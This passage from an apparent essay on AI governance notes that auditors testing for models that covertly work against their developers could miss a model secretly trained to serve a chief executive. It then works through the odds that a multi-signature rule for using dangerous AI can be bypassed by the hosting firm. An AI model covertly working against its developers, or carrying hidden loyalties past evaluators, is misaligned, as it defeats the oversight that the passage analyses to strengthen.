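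Apollo's assessors might also miss a model that a chief executive had secretly trained to serve him. They are mainly testing whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and this model would be doing what its developer's leader intended. The training data that Apollo can see might still contain traces of that loyalty, but someone would have to look for them. The same access could also support the checks that Cotra's proposals need, if companies agreed to let assessors count their internal models and inspect every retraining run.

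### Who enforces the rule?

A rule requiring joint approval still needs someone to run the servers, check the signatures and decide who gets a vote, and whoever does this may be able to ignore the rule. For example, five companies could agree that using a dangerous capability requires two signatures, but the firm hosting the model might be able to use it without any.

Suppose the host has a 1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of it. In the earlier example, requiring two signatures cut the chance of deliberate misuse by the five holders from 4.9% to 0.1%. Including the host raises the total to about 1.1%, still well below 4.9%. Requiring a third signature could lower that total by at most 0.1 percentage points, because the rest comes from the host. Splitting the host's job between two independent firms, both of which must approve each use, would lower the total to about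 0.1%, but either firm could then shut everyone out by refusing.
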